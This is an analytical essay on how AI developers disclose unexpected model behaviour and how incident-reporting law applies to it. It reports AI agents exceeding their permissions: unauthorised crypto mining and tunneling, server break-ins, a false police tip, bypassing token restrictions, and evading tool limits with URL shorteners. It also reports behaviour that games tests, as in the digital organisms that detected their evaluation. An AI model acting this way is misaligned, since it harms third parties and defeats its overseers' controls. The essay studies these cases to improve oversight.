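The ROME finding was easy to overlook. It appears in a subsection called "Safety-Aligned Data Composition", after a long description of how the team collected and filtered its programming data. The team included it to explain why it then made safety training data. The abstract, which is all that many people read, gives benchmark scores and does not mention the episode. The paper came out in December 2025, but the press did not pick up the finding until March 2026. In the meantime, other teams that train agents with reinforcement learning could have checked their own firewalls if they had known about the finding.

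The subsection says plainly that the team did not anticipate the behaviour, and it explains how they noticed it. A sentence in the abstract and a count in the text would have made the finding far more useful without requiring a new experiment.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reported an odder finding more carefully. The finding came from the card's assessment of model welfare, which asks whether a model might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Researchers let two copies of Claude talk to each other with very little instruction. In 90% to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most had moved on to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit phrases, strings of emoji or near-silence. Anthropic called the pattern unexpected and said it had not trained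 the model to do this.

The card also covers a less permissive setting. In automated tests where the model had a particular task or role, the same pattern appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. This rate is the more surprising one, because two chatbots with nothing to do might drift anywhere. Later researchers can use both rates to check whether a newer model does it more or less. They can't tell from the rates what the talk means, since two copies of one model could simply amplify a slight tendency they share, with each reply pushing the next a little further.

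Before AI companies published system cards, many side findings were never published. Researchers in digital evolution, who let computer programs mutate and compete, had for decades told each other stories about programs that met a goal in ways nobody intended. In papers, they tended to treat these episodes as bugs to fix. In 2018 Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues published a collection of the stories, with first-hand accounts from the people involved, because word of mouth is unreliable and stories get lost.

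One of the stories describes behaviour that resembles evaluation awareness, but it predates that idea by many years. Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that reproduced more quickly than its parent. The organisms evolved to detect the inputs of the test environment and stop reproducing there, so they passed the test and went on reproducing quickly outside it. There is no reason to think such tiny programs understood that they were being watched.

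A collection like this shows what can happen and where to look, but not how often it happens.

By September 2026, a side finding could appear in a system card within weeks. Anthropic says it had not tracked biased reasoning closely until it analysed that summer's break-ins. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a numbered subsection on it. Anthropic cites this subsection as evidence that Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 still sometimes reason this way, though significantly less often than older models. Anthropic's separate assessment of the break-ins goes further than most system cards: it describes the limitations of its methods, says the company's own researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant, and includes the Mythos 5 transcript so that outsiders can challenge the interpretation.

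### Telling the developer, and other developers

An outside evaluator who finds something dangerous will often want to tell the developer before the public. Software security has a procedure for this called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately, and the supplier has time to fix it before the details become public. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, an early policy statement, says that the company was piloting a similar process with other AI laboratories and that nobody yet knew what the best practices would be.

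This procedure does not fully suit flaws in language models. A software supplier can usually patch a specific line of code, but a model's developer may have to retrain it and still be unsure that the behaviour has gone. Models from different companies also often share a flaw, so telling only one developer leaves the others exposed.

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed three remedies. People who find a flaw would fill in a standard report, with fields for the system's version, what happened, and how severe and common the problem seems. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. A coordinating centre would send each report to every developer whose models might have the same flaw.

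The standard form would especially help with side findings, because its field for how common the problem is prompts people to count cases. A coordinating centre is harder to set up, because somebody has to pay for it and companies have to trust it with unfixed flaws. But it addresses a gap in how companies learn of problems. Anthropic learned from OpenAI's public announcement that it should review its own evaluations, and it might have found out sooner through a private channel.

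Organisations that a model has harmed need notice even more than other developers do. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the party that caused an incident may hold the main record of it and never look at that record unless an outsider prompts it to. None of the companies in Anthropic's July account had discovered the intrusions themselves, and they might never have done so without Anthropic's notice. The firm advises organisations to require such notice in their contracts with AI developers and testing vendors, and to consider incidents that begin with a vendor they have no contract with.

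### Incident databases

Incident databases collect cases so that people can look for patterns across developers. The OECD's incident monitor builds its entries from news articles, partly with AI. Its entry *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* summarises the case accurately. But the AI-generated explanation of why the case belongs in the database instead describes a wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot, agents that deleted emails, failures at Amazon's cloud service and AI-powered toys. Presumably the software processed an article that covered all of these.

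ROME may well belong in the database, since unauthorised mining uses up somebody's computing power. The mistake still matters to anyone who counts entries, because the stated reason would justify including the lawsuit and not ROME. The monitor also relies on press coverage, so it has no count of episodes, because no article gave one, and it omits any finding that journalists don't notice. Such databases are useful for finding cases, but a researcher should check the original account before relying on an entry.

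### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 computational operations. According to Jones Day's *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards For Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* (2025), these developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

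New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code sets different deadlines for different harms.

| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
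| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Under both SB 53 and the EU's rules, whether an event inside a test counts depends mainly on the harm it caused outside the test. Most of SB 53's definition covers actual harm, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, whether or not the model was being tested at the time. The remark about pizza and the deletion of `build.log` harmed nobody, so they would not count under either set of rules.

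SB 53 has one category of reportable incident that does not require harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to bring it out, so a developer that tests for deception and finds it has nothing to report under this category. The exclusion would not apply if the same deception turned up in a test of programming skill. In this one respect, the law treats a side finding more seriously than a result on the target property, which is sensible because deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it is weaker evidence of what the model does unprompted.

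SB 53 sets a high threshold, however. Jones Day describes a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Claude's break-ins injured nobody, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal them, so they probably fell outside the law. The EU code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits them better.

By October 2026 Anthropic had disclosed further cases, including a false tip about an unsolved homicide that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted to the Philadelphia police. That month, US officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, from the Polish broadcaster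 RMF24, adds that the White House wants notice immediately and says it will not tolerate delay, but has not specified any penalties. The requirement has no catastrophe threshold, so it covers many events that SB 53 does not.

A strict reporting deadline would not have helped Philadelphia much. Claude submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it in late September and told the police in the week of 9 October. More than two months of the delay came before the discovery. SB 53's deadline runs only from when the developer discovers an incident, so it would never apply to a company that didn't read its transcripts. The police called the delay in "detecting and reporting" unacceptable, but the law mostly addresses reporting. Regulators could do more about detection by requiring developers to review a stated share of their runs within a fixed time.

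### Anthropic's promise of criteria

Anthropic publishes system cards when it releases models, and risk reports every three to six months. A finding made a week after either could go unreported for months. In September 2026 Anthropic said it was establishing a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models between system cards, with "clear criteria for what we report and when we report it".

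Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) is part of that effort. It sorts the new cases into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using URL shorteners to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins.

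Publishing such cases suggests a fairly low threshold for reporting, which is encouraging, but readers can't infer the criteria from examples. The September announcement promises criteria without stating them, and "minimal impact" is the company's own judgement. Without written criteria, a month with no reports could mean that nothing happened, that nobody looked, or that the company decided the findings were too minor to mention.

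Useful criteria would be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had broken them. For example, a developer could promise to publish within 30 days of discovering that a model has acted on a system outside the test or evaded monitoring, or that a behaviour has changed a published score by more than one point. It could also promise a quarterly count of the findings it logged but decided not to publish. The count would not expose anyone, and a sudden rise would be worth asking about, as the jump in doubtful ozone readings was.

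### When to withhold or delay

The most familiar reason for withholding details is the risk of misuse. A report that explains how a model broke into a server also explains it to people who want to do the same. In its October report, Anthropic did not name the organisations and described each case in less detail than it otherwise would have, because naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. This risk justifies withholding the names and methods only until the weaknesses are fixed. Even before then, a report can give the number of runs without revealing either.

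The organisations had also asked not to be named. A company that has done nothing wrong may not want customers to read that a stranger's AI got into its database, and if developers ignore such requests, the next victim may cooperate less. But the affected party should make that choice. The Philadelphia police chose to speak the same day and gave the public the date of the tip and some of its wording. A developer that cites other people's privacy should be able to say that those people requested it, as Anthropic did.

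Another reason for delay is that a claim may turn out to be wrong. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint from the critic Nathan Calvin that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked this back. Legislators may have formed a view of the incidents from the letter. But as with the July account, the problem was the explanation, so the letter is not a reason to withhold the bare facts.

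The case for openness is strongest when outsiders can act on a finding, for example by changing passwords, inspecting their own evaluations or no longer relying on a score. It is weaker for a finding like the spiritual conversations, where nobody was in danger and waiting a few months for the next system card did no harm. A team can sort its findings by asking who would act differently if they heard about each one today. If a particular organisation would, the team should tell it first, privately and in full. If every developer that runs similar tests would, the team should publish the facts at once but leave out any method that still works.

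Delay also benefits the company that caused the problem, so outsiders have reason to be suspicious when a report is late. A developer preparing to sell shares or release a model will find it easy to believe that a finding needs another month of checking. The best protection is to set the publication date before the investigation starts and have someone outside the company hold the developer to it. If the explanation isn't ready by then, the developer can publish its counts so far, say what it is withholding and why, and give a date for the rest.
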